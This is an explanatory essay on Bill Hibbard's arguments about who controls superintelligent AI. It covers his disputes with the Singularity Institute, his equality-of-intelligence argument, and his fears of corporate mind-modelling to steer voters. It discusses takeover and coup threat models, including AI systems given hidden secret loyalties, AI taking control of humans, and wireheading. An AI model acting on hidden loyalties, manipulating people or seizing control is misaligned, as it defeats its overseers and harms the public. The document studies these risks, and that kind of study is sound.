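# Bill Hibbard on democratic and corporate control of superintelligence, 2001–2014

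## Who is Bill Hibbard, and whom was he arguing with?

Bill Hibbard (born 1948) is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who has written since 2001 about the politics of superintelligence, meaning a machine much more intelligent than any human, which he calls a "super-intelligent machine". He argued that companies and governments would be the ones with the money to build such machines, and would design them to serve their own profit and power. In his view, only a broad public movement pushing for government regulation could prevent this.

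He argued his case mainly on internet mailing lists, to a small circle of AI researchers and futurists. His chief opponent there was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its people also thought superintelligence could be catastrophic, but they expected the catastrophe to come from someone building an unsafe machine, in which case it would hardly matter who had meant to control it.

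### From weather graphics to machine intelligence

Hibbard spent most of his career working on weather images. As he recounts in *My Career at SSEC* (2006), he studied mathematics at Wisconsin, earned a master's degree in computer science there in 1974, and lost his early career to alcohol before he quit drinking in 1977. The next year he joined the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC) as a programmer under its founding director, Verner Suomi, a pioneer of weather satellites. He worked there until he retired in 2004, except for a period at two small companies in the early 1980s. He finished his PhD in 1995, at 47.

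He made his name with software that turns the output of weather models into images. Vis5D let a scientist explore a simulated storm interactively in three dimensions. *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, ACM SIGGRAPH's set of his conference biographies, dates it to 1988. The "5D" refers to three dimensions of space, one of time, and one for the different quantities, such as wind and temperature. Hibbard thought Cave5D, a 1994 version for a virtual-reality room, was a novelty of little use. VisAD was more ambitious, a general toolkit that other programmers could use to build their own visualisation systems. He gave Vis5D away under a licence that let anyone read and change the source code, and he believes it was the first open-source visualisation system. According to SSEC, the US Environmental Protection Agency used Vis5D to look at models of air quality.

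Very little of this work was AI. The closest was a program for the board game Othello, which he wrote for fun on the centre's weather computers. It searched ahead through possible moves and used machine learning to tune how it scored board positions. Nobody at the centre could beat it. He told On Wisconsin, the university's alumni magazine, that he had followed AI since the mid-1960s, and in 2000 he began to study it seriously.

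Since 1999 Hibbard had run VisFiles, a column in the quarterly newsletter of SIGGRAPH, the main professional society for computer graphics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had just given a popular keynote at the society's conference, predicting intelligent machines in about 30 years. Hibbard (2001) departed from the column's usual subject to respond in *Super-intelligent Machines*. He thought Kurzweil too optimistic and guessed "within about 100 years". The column summarised a book he had in draft, which came out in 2002 under almost the same title. In a 2003 column he attacked the steady lengthening of copyright and Microsoft's campaign against the programming language Java, so his concern about corporate power over technology extended well beyond superintelligence.

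### Rewards, takeoffs and Friendly AI

Hibbard bases his account of the mind on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a reward. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he describes a mind as a collection of such learning processes, each taking in information and producing behaviour.

A program learning chess might receive one point for a win and nothing for a loss. The point comes only at the end of the game, perhaps thirty moves after the decisive one, so the program has to work out which moves earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hibbard's answer is that the learner needs a world model (he says "simulation model"), an internal representation of what leads to what. The program can use this model to trace a win back to its causes and to predict the results of moves it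 has never made.

The remaining ingredient is a discount rate, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. A reward *r* expected *t* steps ahead is usually valued at γ^*t* × *r*, where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 expected ten steps ahead is worth about 3.5 when γ is 0.9 and about 9 when γ is 0.99, so a learner with the higher γ gives far more weight to later rewards. Hibbard cared about this number because he wanted machines to serve people's long-term satisfaction with their lives, and a machine that discounts the future heavily will favor whatever pleases them now.

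But the reward matters most for his politics. He calls it the "reinforcement value" and treats it as the machine's basic goal. A machine rewarded for its owner's profits learns to raise profits. He also holds that intelligence and values are independent, so we have no reason to expect a more intelligent machine to replace that goal with a nicer one.

The singularity is the point at which machines design ever more intelligent successors, so that intelligence rises explosively. Hibbard took the idea from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, along with Vinge's warning that nobody can predict much about what happens after it.

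People disagreed sharply about how fast machines would become superintelligent. In a hard takeoff, a single system built on some radical insight improves itself to superintelligence very fast. In a soft takeoff, machines get there gradually, over years or decades. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, thought this disagreement underlay all the others, since only a slow rise leaves time for regulation and peer review. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff. Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, expected a soft one. He wrote that the first intelligent machines might be decades away because nobody had made real progress on connecting words to experience. A program cannot reason intelligently about horses, he argued, if the word "horse" is tied to no sight, sound or smell. He allowed further years or decades between those first machines and the singularity,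 partly because even a fast learner needs long experience to develop good judgement.

Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it becomes more capable.

### The lists, the Institute and the conferences

The Institute's leading writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow who wrote its main design document, *Creating Friendly AI*. Much of the arguing took place on two mailing lists, SL4 and AGI. SL4 was for people who took the singularity seriously, and AGI was for people interested in artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn and reason across the range of tasks humans can do.

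On 9 May 2003 Hibbard sent both lists a four-point attack on the Institute's guidelines and also posted it on his website. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) first complained that the Institute ignored politics. Yudkowsky answered a little over five hours later, and the argument continued for weeks. By Hibbard's count, most SL4 members sided with the Institute against regulation.

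Goertzel's views were somewhere between those of the camps. He shared the enthusiasm for building AGI but disputed what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea". In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he summarized it as the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably go through a hard takeoff, which would likely end in disaster. He complained that he had never found a clear logical argument for it.

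Members of the wider transhumanist movement want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Hibbard saw a strong libertarian strand in the movement, hostile to any political control of biotechnology or AI. The movement also had a democratic wing. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which carried Hibbard's *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* in 2008. He uses "social contract" to mean the laws, morals and conventions by which people live together. A 2007 talk on the IEET's website proposed licensing machine minds with dangerous abilities, much as states license weapons and cars, and putting the most dangerous under accountable democratic government. Hibbard also recommended the work of James Hughes, who argued for a democratic transhumanism.

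The field's annual conference began in 2008 with AGI-08, and Hibbard gave papers at five of the first seven. They brought him closer to the people he had criticised. In 2012 he had a long written exchange, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director. That December one of Hibbard's papers won the Institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper, and he became one of its research associates.

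### The two positions

Hibbard's 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines* has three main parts, and his 2001 column summarizes the reasoning behind each. In the first, "Humans will Create Super-intelligent Machines", he argues that physical brains produce minds, so people will eventually learn to build minds. In the second, he argues that such machines "Must Love all Humans". He thought written laws of robotics were too ambiguous to bind a machine that could look for loopholes, so he wanted designers to reward the machine for the happiness of all people and give it no interests of its own. This part includes the chapters on public policy and on "Public Education and Control", because he looked to an informed public to insist on such a design. In the third, he asks whether humans should become superintelligent machines themselves. He expected that most would eventually want to, for longer life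 and greater intelligence, and he proposed to make learning to love everyone a condition. The second and third parts also reflect a worry about equality. Hibbard thought political equality depended on human minds differing little from one another, and superintelligence would open a much larger gap.

The Institute was concerned with a different kind of AI. In his reply of May 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI to fear is one that rapidly improves itself. He considered programs that cannot do so a matter of "ordinary politics", however large their social effects. He wanted a Friendly AI to grow morally, as people and civilisations do, by a method that represented the whole species. He argued that if its builders kept to that standard, there would be no conflict of interest, and that anyone able to build such an AI would understand it too well to use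 it for something petty. Anyone who tried to build an AI for profit or conquest would, he thought, get the design wrong and accidentally destroy the world, themselves included. In his view, the outcome therefore depended on whether somebody solved a very hard scientific problem first. Hibbard instead saw three policy choices: ban AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000; allow it without rules, which he took to be the Institute's position; or allow it and regulate it, as he wanted. He drafted a rule when the Institute asked for one.

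### Hibbard's main texts, 2001–2014

Hibbard keeps a dated list of his writings on the web, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, and SSEC has a shorter list of his formal publications. They include papers, essays and a 2005 *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, which answers a later proposal by Yudkowsky. The web list also has short stories about the singularity and many letters to the *New York Times*, some of them unpublished. His work becomes much more mathematical after 2008, and someone who read only the later papers could take him for a purely technical writer. But he told Muehlhauser in a 2015 interview, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that ever since his first paper he had thought the largest risks were political rather than technical.

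| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | *Super-intelligent Machines* (column) | His basic position in brief |
| 2002 | *Super-Intelligent Machines* (book) | The full case, in three parts |
| 2002 | *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* | Why to design a machine's motives instead of writing laws for it |
| February 2003 | *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (column) | Monopoly, copyright and other public questions about computing |
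| May 2003 | *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* | The Institute's neglect of politics and its undefined terms |
| July 2004 | *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* | How intelligence works |
| July 2005 | *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* | The case for a public movement to regulate machine motives |
| October 2005 | Review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* | Praise for the book, and a complaint that it neglects the dangers |
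| December 2005 | *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* | Yudkowsky's 2004 plan for an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better |
| May 2006 | Comment on the 2006 Singularity Summit | A request for a speaker who favours regulating AI without banning it |
| June 2006 | *Reply to AIRisk* | An answer to Yudkowsky's criticism of his 2001 design |
| January 2008 | *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* | What new kinds of mind do to the assumptions behind social life |
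| March 2008 | *Open Source AI* | Open-source development of AI |
| March 2008 | *AI Politics* (talk) | The politics of AI, for the first AGI conference |
| August 2011 | *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (talk) | The equality argument, in under ten minutes |
| May 2012 | *Model-based Utility Functions* | How to design an agent that will not choose to delude itself |
| July 2012 | *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* | The dangers of AI, debated with the Institute's director |
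| September 2012 | *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* | A correction to his first publication on the subject |
| September 2012 | *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* | The prize-winning paper: an agent design meant to avoid known kinds of risk |
| November 2014 | *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (book) | His technical work collected, with a chapter on politics |

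## Why did he think superintelligence threatened political equality?

Hibbard believed that people won equal rights partly because no human being is vastly more intelligent than the rest. He called this the "rough equality of intelligence", and he expected technology to end it. Hibbard's 2005 paper on the ethics and politics of superintelligence has the fullest version of the argument, which comes down to five steps:

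1. Intelligence is the ultimate source of power in the world.
2. Humans all have roughly the same intelligence.
3. That equality, together with the social instincts humans evolved, has produced a long trend toward equal rights.
4. Superintelligent machines, and human brains enlarged by technology, will end the rough equality.
5. The trend toward equal rights may therefore reverse, leaving a few to rule everyone else.

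He meant the last step as a warning. He thought a public that understood the danger could still prevent it, because designers will choose the motives of machines, whereas evolution fixed human motives.

To support his claim about power, he pointed out that humans rule over every other species and can even defeat microbes. Among humans, he wrote, power depends on weapons, organisation and persuasion, all of which he considered inventions of intelligence. His claims about equality required more argument because they depended on a theory of where ethics comes from.

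### Ethics as a bargain

Hibbard thought ethics came from human nature. Working in groups helped individuals survive, so people evolved emotions that make cooperation possible, such as gratitude, sympathy, guilt and shame. His best evidence was the Wason selection test. Usually, a researcher shows people four cards and asks which ones they must turn over to check a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." Most people get it wrong, but they do far better when a logically identical rule concerns an obligation, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18." Hibbard concluded that the brain has dedicated processes for handling social obligations, especially for noticing cheating.

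He then traced how the terms of cooperation have changed. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that self-interested people accept a social contract because it makes their competition peaceful. Hobbes gave rulers and subjects different rights, but in modern societies everyone has the same rights, and special powers belong to offices that people hold temporarily. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who uses the word "ought" must apply it in the same way to similar actions, whoever performs them. John Rawls argued that people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, would want as much freedom as is compatible with the freedom of others, and a distribution of wealth that does the most for the worst off.

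Hibbard thought research on happiness supported Rawls. Extra money makes people happier, but by less and less as they get richer, so society should bring everyone up to basic happiness before adding to the fortunes of the wealthy. Communist states had promised equal results and failed to produce enough wealth, and he took the lesson that people work harder when their results depend on their efforts. He treated the right balance between equal opportunity and equal results as an open dispute. He believed the social contract had been moving toward equality overall, citing the end of slavery in most places, the replacement of monarchies by democracies, and the spread of public education and social welfare.

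In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues for his own version of rough equality: even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so everyone has a reason to come to terms. Hibbard did not use this passage, but it fills a gap in his argument. Someone who has nothing to fear from other people and nothing to gain from their help does not need to bargain with them.

### How equal are human minds?

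The equality argument first appears in the 2001 column. Hibbard wrote that the highest IQ in history was about 200, only twice the average, while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. He then applied the comparison to people, arguing that those who stayed in their bodies would be "totally at the mercy" of those who had moved into machines. *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (Hibbard, 2003) applied it to machine intelligence in general and added the examples of trucks and buildings, the largest of which are also thousands of times bigger than average. He thought the coming debate over whose interests intelligent machines serve would lead either to more democracy or to "totalitarian rule by a few".

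Hibbard made the comparison because biology keeps brains within narrow limits, while people build trucks and computers in whatever size somebody will pay for. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) expected that minds, "when they become artifacts", would vary as widely as ships and buildings do.

The IQ figure does little to support this. Test designers set the average score at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. A score of 200 is therefore 6.7 standard deviations above average, which is extraordinarily rare, but it does not mean that the person has twice as much of anything. If the designers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the same spread, the same person would score 1,100, just 10% above average. IQ has no true zero, as weight does, so "twice the IQ" is not meaningful for people in the way that "a thousand times heavier" is for trucks.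 Hibbard seems to have noticed the difficulty. In his 2008 paper on the social contract, he said it is hard to understand what a machine IQ of a million would mean, and suggested instead counting how many people a mind can know well, which he put at about 200 for humans.

By 2005 he was using the chess champion Garry Kasparov as his example instead. Computers had matched the skill that sets Kasparov apart from other people, but they were still far from matching the skills he shares with everyone, such as language and movement. Hibbard inferred that differences in human intelligence are "mostly at the margins". This is a better argument, since it compares what people have in common with what divides them. But it treats whatever is hard for computers as the bulk of intelligence, and that keeps changing. Computers can now hold a fluent conversation, yet nobody concludes that language was always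 a marginal skill. Small differences may also matter a good deal. Hibbard himself wrote in 2001 that one region of Einstein's brain was about 20% larger than average, "and look what that did for him".

### When money buys a better mind

Hibbard broadened the argument in the 2008 paper. He wrote that laws and customs are based on three assumptions: that people have roughly the same intelligence, that they share a set of motives, and that they have limited and roughly equal lifespans. He expected technology to invalidate all three.

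Because people have similar intelligence, they can say that a competitive economy offers equal opportunity, and citizens can argue with one another. Hibbard compared an ordinary person facing a superintelligent mind to a young child listening to adults, though the gap would be much larger. If such minds had motives like ours, they would exclude ordinary people from important decisions, as adults exclude children.

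He thought unequal legal rights would certainly follow, because the law already treats people differently according to their mental abilities. The US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002). Many jurisdictions excuse defendants whose mental illness kept them from understanding that they were doing wrong. Children often have a separate legal system, and animals have a very different legal status. Hibbard also listed the compulsory sterilisation of people with intellectual disabilities, which the US and other countries practised in the first half of the twentieth century. These precedents make it plausible that the law would distinguish between natural and enhanced minds, but not that the weaker minds would fare badly in every respect, since *Atkins* protects people with intellectual disabilities. The treatment of children is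 probably closest to what he feared, because adults look after them but do not let them vote.

Tax codes and other laws depend on people sharing ordinary human motives, and minds built only for profit or power would not share them. Hibbard already saw a mild form of this problem in mining companies whose distant operations poison indigenous people, which would horrify shareholders if they encountered it in their own lives. Although the law can punish a person who acts without compassion, he doubted that it could cope with a superintelligent mind that had none.

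Limited lifespans matter because retirement benefits and inheritance taxes depend on people dying. If the owner of a fortune lives indefinitely, inheritance tax is never due. For example, if a fortune grew by 5% a year in an economy that grew by 3%, its share of that economy would grow about 47-fold in 200 years.

Hibbard wrote that some people already have nearly a million times the wealth of the average person, even in democratic societies where intelligence is roughly uniform. In the worst case, they would be able to buy correspondingly better brains, use them in their own interest and live indefinitely, and would then "essentially own and rule the world".

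He returned to this in his short 2011 talk, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, where he described a feedback loop between wealth and intelligence. A person's intelligence would depend on how large a brain they could afford, and their wealth would depend on their intelligence, so those who started ahead would pull further ahead. Eventually the most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of decisions about society. He counted the machines that serve people as well as their own brains, so the loop could start without brain implants.

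The gap would keep growing only if a bigger brain always brought a higher rate of return, which Hibbard did not argue. If the advantage levels off beyond a certain size, poorer people eventually reach that size too. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, so the gap stops widening but does not close.

In the more original, political half of the talk, Hibbard predicted plenty of support for preventing an AI from taking control of all humans and for preventing "wireheading", in which an AI stimulates its own reward instead of doing its job, because the rich and powerful want protection from both, as everyone does. But he thought politics would probably favour combining AI with wealthy and powerful people, and he considered that pairing of superior intelligence with corruptible human nature "the greatest AI threat". If he was right, a society could lose its democracy even after solving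 the safety problems that worry its elite.

Hibbard's 2014 book gives a gentler picture of daily life. He thought that in the most likely future, ordinary people would be unable to compete, but the most intelligent minds would provide for them out of compassion, leaving them free for family, friends, sports and art. He called this bread and circuses, though "really great" ones. Ordinary people would still have no voice in the future of humanity, so their comfort did not resolve his concern, which had always been about who decides.

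### Machines that replace workers and soldiers

Hibbard described two routes to elite rule that do not require enlarging anyone's brain. The simpler one is economic. He expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people, which would mean 100% unemployment at a time when machines could make everyone wealthy. In *Open Source AI*, he wrote that under existing law the wealth would go to the machines' owners, and the vast majority of people would have no way to support themselves.

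He connected this distant prospect to an existing American debate over Social Security, the US public pension system. Social Security bases its policy on 75-year projections, and in 2004 its trustees expected its trust fund to run out in 2042. In *Social Security and the coming Productivity Explosion*, an op-ed he submitted to the *New York Times*, Hibbard (2004) objected to their assumption that productivity would grow by 1.6% a year from 2012 to 2078. It had grown by 2.5% a year over the previous decade. By 2078, output per hour would be about 2.9 times its 2012 level with 1.6% annual growth, and about 5.1 times with 2.5%. If machines learned to think during that period, he wrote, productivity would become essentially infinite.

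Reformers at the time wanted to raise the retirement age or move people into individual investment accounts. Hibbard preferred the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion to lower the retirement age in stages until it reached birth, so that the pension became an income for everyone. He thought private accounts were exactly the wrong reform because they would dismantle a way of sharing wealth just before society needed it most. He also expected communist ideas to return to political debate, merged with liberal democracy. The old objection that people need a reason to work loses its force when machines do the work.

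Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it becomes "infinite" whenever the hours fall to zero, even if the output is modest. Hibbard also claimed that scarcity would end this century, but that does not follow, since land, energy and raw materials would still be limited. His political argument requires only the unemployment, because people who cannot earn a living must depend on whoever controls the machines, or on a government able to tax them.

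The other route is military. In 2005 the US was developing Future Combat Systems, a project to automate and network the battlefield, at an estimated cost of $127 billion. Hibbard called it the largest project in the country's military history. In the longer term, he argued, intelligent weapons would let a small group rule "without the need for the cooperation of citizen soldiers". He made the same point about citizen armies in the slides for his 2007 talk. He did not explain the mechanism, but many coups and crackdowns have failed because soldiers refused to fire, and a weapon that needs no soldier removes that check. In *Open Source AI* he added that selfish use of AI would harm an elite less than selfish use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear war destroys productive capacity and the legitimacy of those who start it, whereas AI leaves the economy intact and its owners stronger.

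*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the AI strategy research organisation Forethought, develops this idea in much more detail. Davidson and colleagues consider how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Their starting point is close to Hibbard's. They argue that even dictators today rely on other people, because military force requires personnel and governments rely on civil servants. They go further than Hibbard by applying this point to government work of all kinds. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen in established democracies.

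Forethought identifies three sources of risk. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into an AI that are hard to detect. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. Hibbard's citizen-soldier argument covers the military part of the first risk, and he anticipated the third when he worried that the rich would buy superior minds. He did not consider secret loyalties in the citizen-soldier argument, though an army could unknowingly buy machines that obey someone else and find out too late.

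The remedies differ more. Hibbard wanted to ban weapons more intelligent than humans, citing the treaties against chemical and biological weapons as precedents. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also argue that governments should oversee these projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures fit the danger better than a treaty does, because treaties restrain governments from attacking one another, and here the threat comes from inside a government. A president planning a coup would be the person responsible for keeping the treaty. Still, a ban would make such weapons scarcer, and the newer proposals also depend on officials willing to enforce them.

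Hadshar has since put equal emphasis on slower routes to power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control over everyone else without a coup. By late 2025 she was warning that rising economic inequality and people's declining ability to understand the world could be just as dangerous as a coup. These concerns are closer to the feedback loop in Hibbard's 2011 talk.

### Objections, and the weakest premises

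Hibbard submitted the 2005 paper to a symposium on machine ethics run by AAAI, the main American society for AI research. The organisers turned it down but invited him to present a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that the reviewing was poor and that the programme included no serious discussion of near-total unemployment. He also published a hostile review with his replies inserted in the text.

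Some of the reviewer's objections were weak. The reviewer found "many errors/oversimplifications" in the background sections without naming one. The reviewer asked why intelligent machines would value everyone's happiness, and Hibbard replied that he was prescribing this, not predicting it. The reviewer also saw a near-contradiction in machines that participate in society and yet exist to serve humans. Hibbard answered that he had never proposed equal participation. The reviewer doubted that ethicists would settle moral disputes by a vote, and cited the gun lobby against Hibbard's claim that people broadly accept regulation of dangerous machines. Hibbard pointed out that gun control is an ethical question that politics settles. He was right that politics decides such questions, but a vote cannot show that the winning side has the better moral argument.

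The reviewer's objections to the first three premises were stronger. The reviewer called the claim that intelligence is the ultimate source of power "surely false". Hibbard repeated his examples about other species and human inventions. These support the claim for humanity as a whole, but much less for individuals. Generals rarely invent the rifles their armies use, and very intelligent people often work for less intelligent ones. In human societies, power tends to go to whoever controls the products of intelligence. Hibbard could accept this correction without weakening his argument much, since his main worry was about who would own the machines.

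The reviewer also doubted that people have roughly equal intelligence. Hibbard answered that they do in comparison with future machines, and that some educated people mistake a lack of schooling for a lack of intelligence. The comparison is true almost by definition, since any two people look alike next to a mind a million times more capable, and so do a person and a dog. To explain equal rights, he needs a different kind of equality, in which people are close enough in ability that citizens can understand those who govern them and hold them to account. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) states the premise in this more useful form, arguing that theories of government presuppose "a rough cognitive comparability between governors and governed". Rost tests the assumption against six standards, including legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination.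 Existing institutions that do not answer to a majority vote have real but limited advantages in ability over the public. For a superintelligent authority, Rost finds structural failures on four of the six standards.

Hibbard's weakest premise is that rough equality of intelligence produced the trend toward equal rights. The reviewer questioned whether there was such a trend, given Hibbard's view that people are self-interested, and Hibbard had a fair answer in the decline of slavery and monarchy. The cause is much harder to establish. People were about as equal in intelligence under the pharaohs as they are now, yet slavery and monarchy lasted for thousands of years, so equal intelligence cannot by itself explain their decline. Neither can the social instincts he added in 2005, which are just as old. *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, an undated abstract, goes further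 and calls the uniformity of mental ability "the source" of the movement toward equality. Uniform ability can at most have made equality possible once something else had started the change.

That something else may be industry. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a 2025 podcast episode with Davidson, credits the Industrial Revolution with creating the conditions for democracy, because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. The essay series *Intelligence Curse* likewise warns of a coming "crisis of human irrelevance". In 2017 Hibbard copied onto his web list a similar remark by the political scientist Ivan Krastev, that Silicon Valley's technology could push Western societies toward authoritarian politics as natural resources had done in Russia. Governments that get their income from oil can ignore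 their citizens, and they could do the same if their income came from machines.

This explanation reaches Hibbard's conclusion through his arguments about jobs and soldiers, which he treated as secondary. It also implies that the danger could arrive well before superintelligence, because rulers stop needing the public once machines can work and fight about as well as ordinary people and reliably obey orders.

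## How did he expect corporations and governments to use AI on the public?

Hibbard expected companies and governments to learn enough about each person to predict what they would buy and how they would vote, and then to steer those choices. He thought this power would grow out of services that people like, because a search engine or a talking machine collects knowledge about its users as it helps them. He developed the idea over several years, starting from a complaint about copyright.

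### Copyright chips and Standard Oil

Hibbard began his 2003 column, *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?*, by welcoming a "new practical freedom of speech". People in democracies had long been free to criticise their leaders, but few could reach an audience without a newspaper or a broadcaster until cheap computers and the internet let almost anyone do so. He had needed this freedom himself at the centre in Madison, which he wrote had turned into "a mini repressive state" after Verner Suomi's time. He said that giving his software away online let him deal directly with users and bypass the people obstructing him.

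The same technology let millions of people copy music illegally, and media companies persuaded Congress to pass the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break a copy-protection system or even to publish a method for doing so. Hibbard wrote the column wearing a T-shirt with the algorithm for decoding DVDs on the back. Four dollars of the shirt's price had gone to a legal fund to overturn the law. He thought Congress had made a new exception to free speech merely to make copyright easier to enforce. In his view, ordinary prosecution would have been enough, because few people will risk a conviction to save a few dollars.

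He was more worried about a plan to build copyright enforcement into computer hardware. Under the Trusted Computing Platform Architecture, a chip would check what software a computer was running, so that sellers could withhold songs and films from programs they had not approved. A computer that can play a song can usually copy it too, so preventing all copying requires control over every program that might access the file. Drawing on the security researcher Ross Anderson, Hibbard concluded that the plan could work only by controlling "everything that you say and hear on-line". He wrote that voters would throw out a politician who proposed putting a government chip in their heads, but might accept one in the phones, televisions and computers they use to talk to each other.

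He thought the companies behind the chip wanted to protect copyrights, not to censor anyone, but the chip could also be used to shut out competitors. The maker of a word processor could mark its files so that no competing program could open them, and media companies could keep independent artists from distributing their own work. Programmers would also have to pay a certification fee whenever they modified a program, which would be ruinous for free software because volunteers modify it constantly.

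The title refers to how a monopoly in one layer of an economy can spread to the next. Without antitrust prosecution, Hibbard argued, Standard Oil could have refused to sell petrol to anyone driving a car it had not made. It would then have gained control of car manufacturing, and eventually of the whole US economy. He thought Microsoft, which he referred to only as "the operating system monopoly", had already done this with web browsers and would use trusted computing to extend its control to the internet. But he expected the public to get fed up eventually and elect a government that would enforce the antitrust laws.

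His forecast about Microsoft was wrong. Trusted-computing chips became common, and Windows 11 requires one, but they mostly protect passwords and encrypted disks. Microsoft never came to dominate web search or phones. Apple came closer to what he described, since for years it decided which programs an ordinary iPhone owner could install. Hibbard soon turned his attention mainly to Google, which the 2003 column mentions only as a search engine that China had once blocked.

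### From search histories to models of minds

Hibbard's 2008 paper on the social contract has his clearest account of how a company could gain power over its users, starting with the records it keeps on them. Hibbard noted that Google's servers already kept the search histories of hundreds of millions of people. These histories are unusually revealing because people type in worries about illness or money that they might not mention to a friend. In *Temptation*, Hibbard (2009) added that Google would be able to follow people's locations through their phones, work out who was meeting whom, and track what they bought.

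Next, he expected that once servers could talk in human languages, the search histories would turn into "detailed simulation models of our minds". These would be like the world model he thought a chess program needs, but of a person. He did not explain why conversation would make so much difference. One likely reason is that it allows experiments. A server can guess from a woman's searches whether she would support a higher petrol tax. In conversation, it can bring up the tax, try an argument, see how she responds, and try a different argument the next week.

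Hibbard saw Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as evidence that machines would learn to converse. Watson learned language from statistics on huge amounts of online text. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) predicted that once machines could connect such statistics with sensory data, they would win a debate against anyone who argued that they did not understand language. Watson beat two human champions on air in February 2011, and Hibbard's own list indicates that he wrote *When Future Watsons Play Politics* about two weeks later. Chatbots have since become fluent mainly by training on text, with less sensory data than he expected.

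The last step is to influence people. Campaigns and advertisers have relied on population statistics, such as how women over fifty in a certain suburb tend to vote. A server with a model of each person would instead work from the political and economic behaviour of almost every individual. It could test a message on the models before sending it to the people. Hibbard also thought the server could understand large-scale social interactions in a "single thought", so it would see how one person's change of mind affects friends and colleagues. In a close election, it might identify the few thousand people whose votes would decide the result and work out what to tell each of them.

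This mechanism also favours whoever already has the records. In January 2017 Hibbard copied onto his web list a remark by Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, that a better algorithm puts a company ahead by only a year or so, while data is the real barrier to competitors. A new company can hire good researchers, but it cannot easily obtain ten years of other people's searches. That October Hibbard summed up his concern by saying that in the twentieth century human minds made mathematical models of things to understand and control them, and that in the twenty-first things would make mathematical models of human minds for the same purpose.

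### Counting the people a mind knows

Hibbard preferred to measure intelligence by the number of people a mind can know well, rather than by IQ. A human can know about 200 people well, and he expected that large servers that model their users would eventually know billions. He offered the number as a measure of intelligence "relevant to power in the human world", and did not claim that it measured intelligence as a whole.

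OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If a human knows 200 people well, a chatbot that knew all those users well would know 4 million times as many. But a chatbot can serve people without knowing them. The same trained network answers everybody, and many users ask only for a recipe or a corrected email. The company may store their conversations, and the chatbot may keep notes on them, but storing a conversation doesn't by itself produce a model that predicts what the user will do. If only one user in a hundred has confided enough for the chatbot to know them well, the ratio is still 40,000. Nobody has measured the true share, which depends on what "well" means.

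Hibbard never defined it. A reasonable test would be whether the machine can predict a person as accurately as a friend can, since he judged a machine's model of the world by the accuracy of its predictions. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell ran a version of this test in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). They used Facebook "likes" to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire, and compared the predictions with the judgements of people who knew the participants. With about 10 likes the computer did better than a work colleague, and with about 300 it did slightly better than a spouse. Five personality traits describe very little of a mind, but the computer needed only a crude statistical model and a list of likes, which is far less than a search company or a chatbot company has.

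A bigger problem for the measure is that a mind can know people without having power over them. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of about 16 million. At 200 people each, they could know the entire population well, but the state still collapsed. Hibbard could fairly reply that those 90,000 minds could not combine what they knew, while a single server can. But that means the number of people a mind knows does not by itself determine how much it can do with them.

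### Why he expected voluntary restraint to fail

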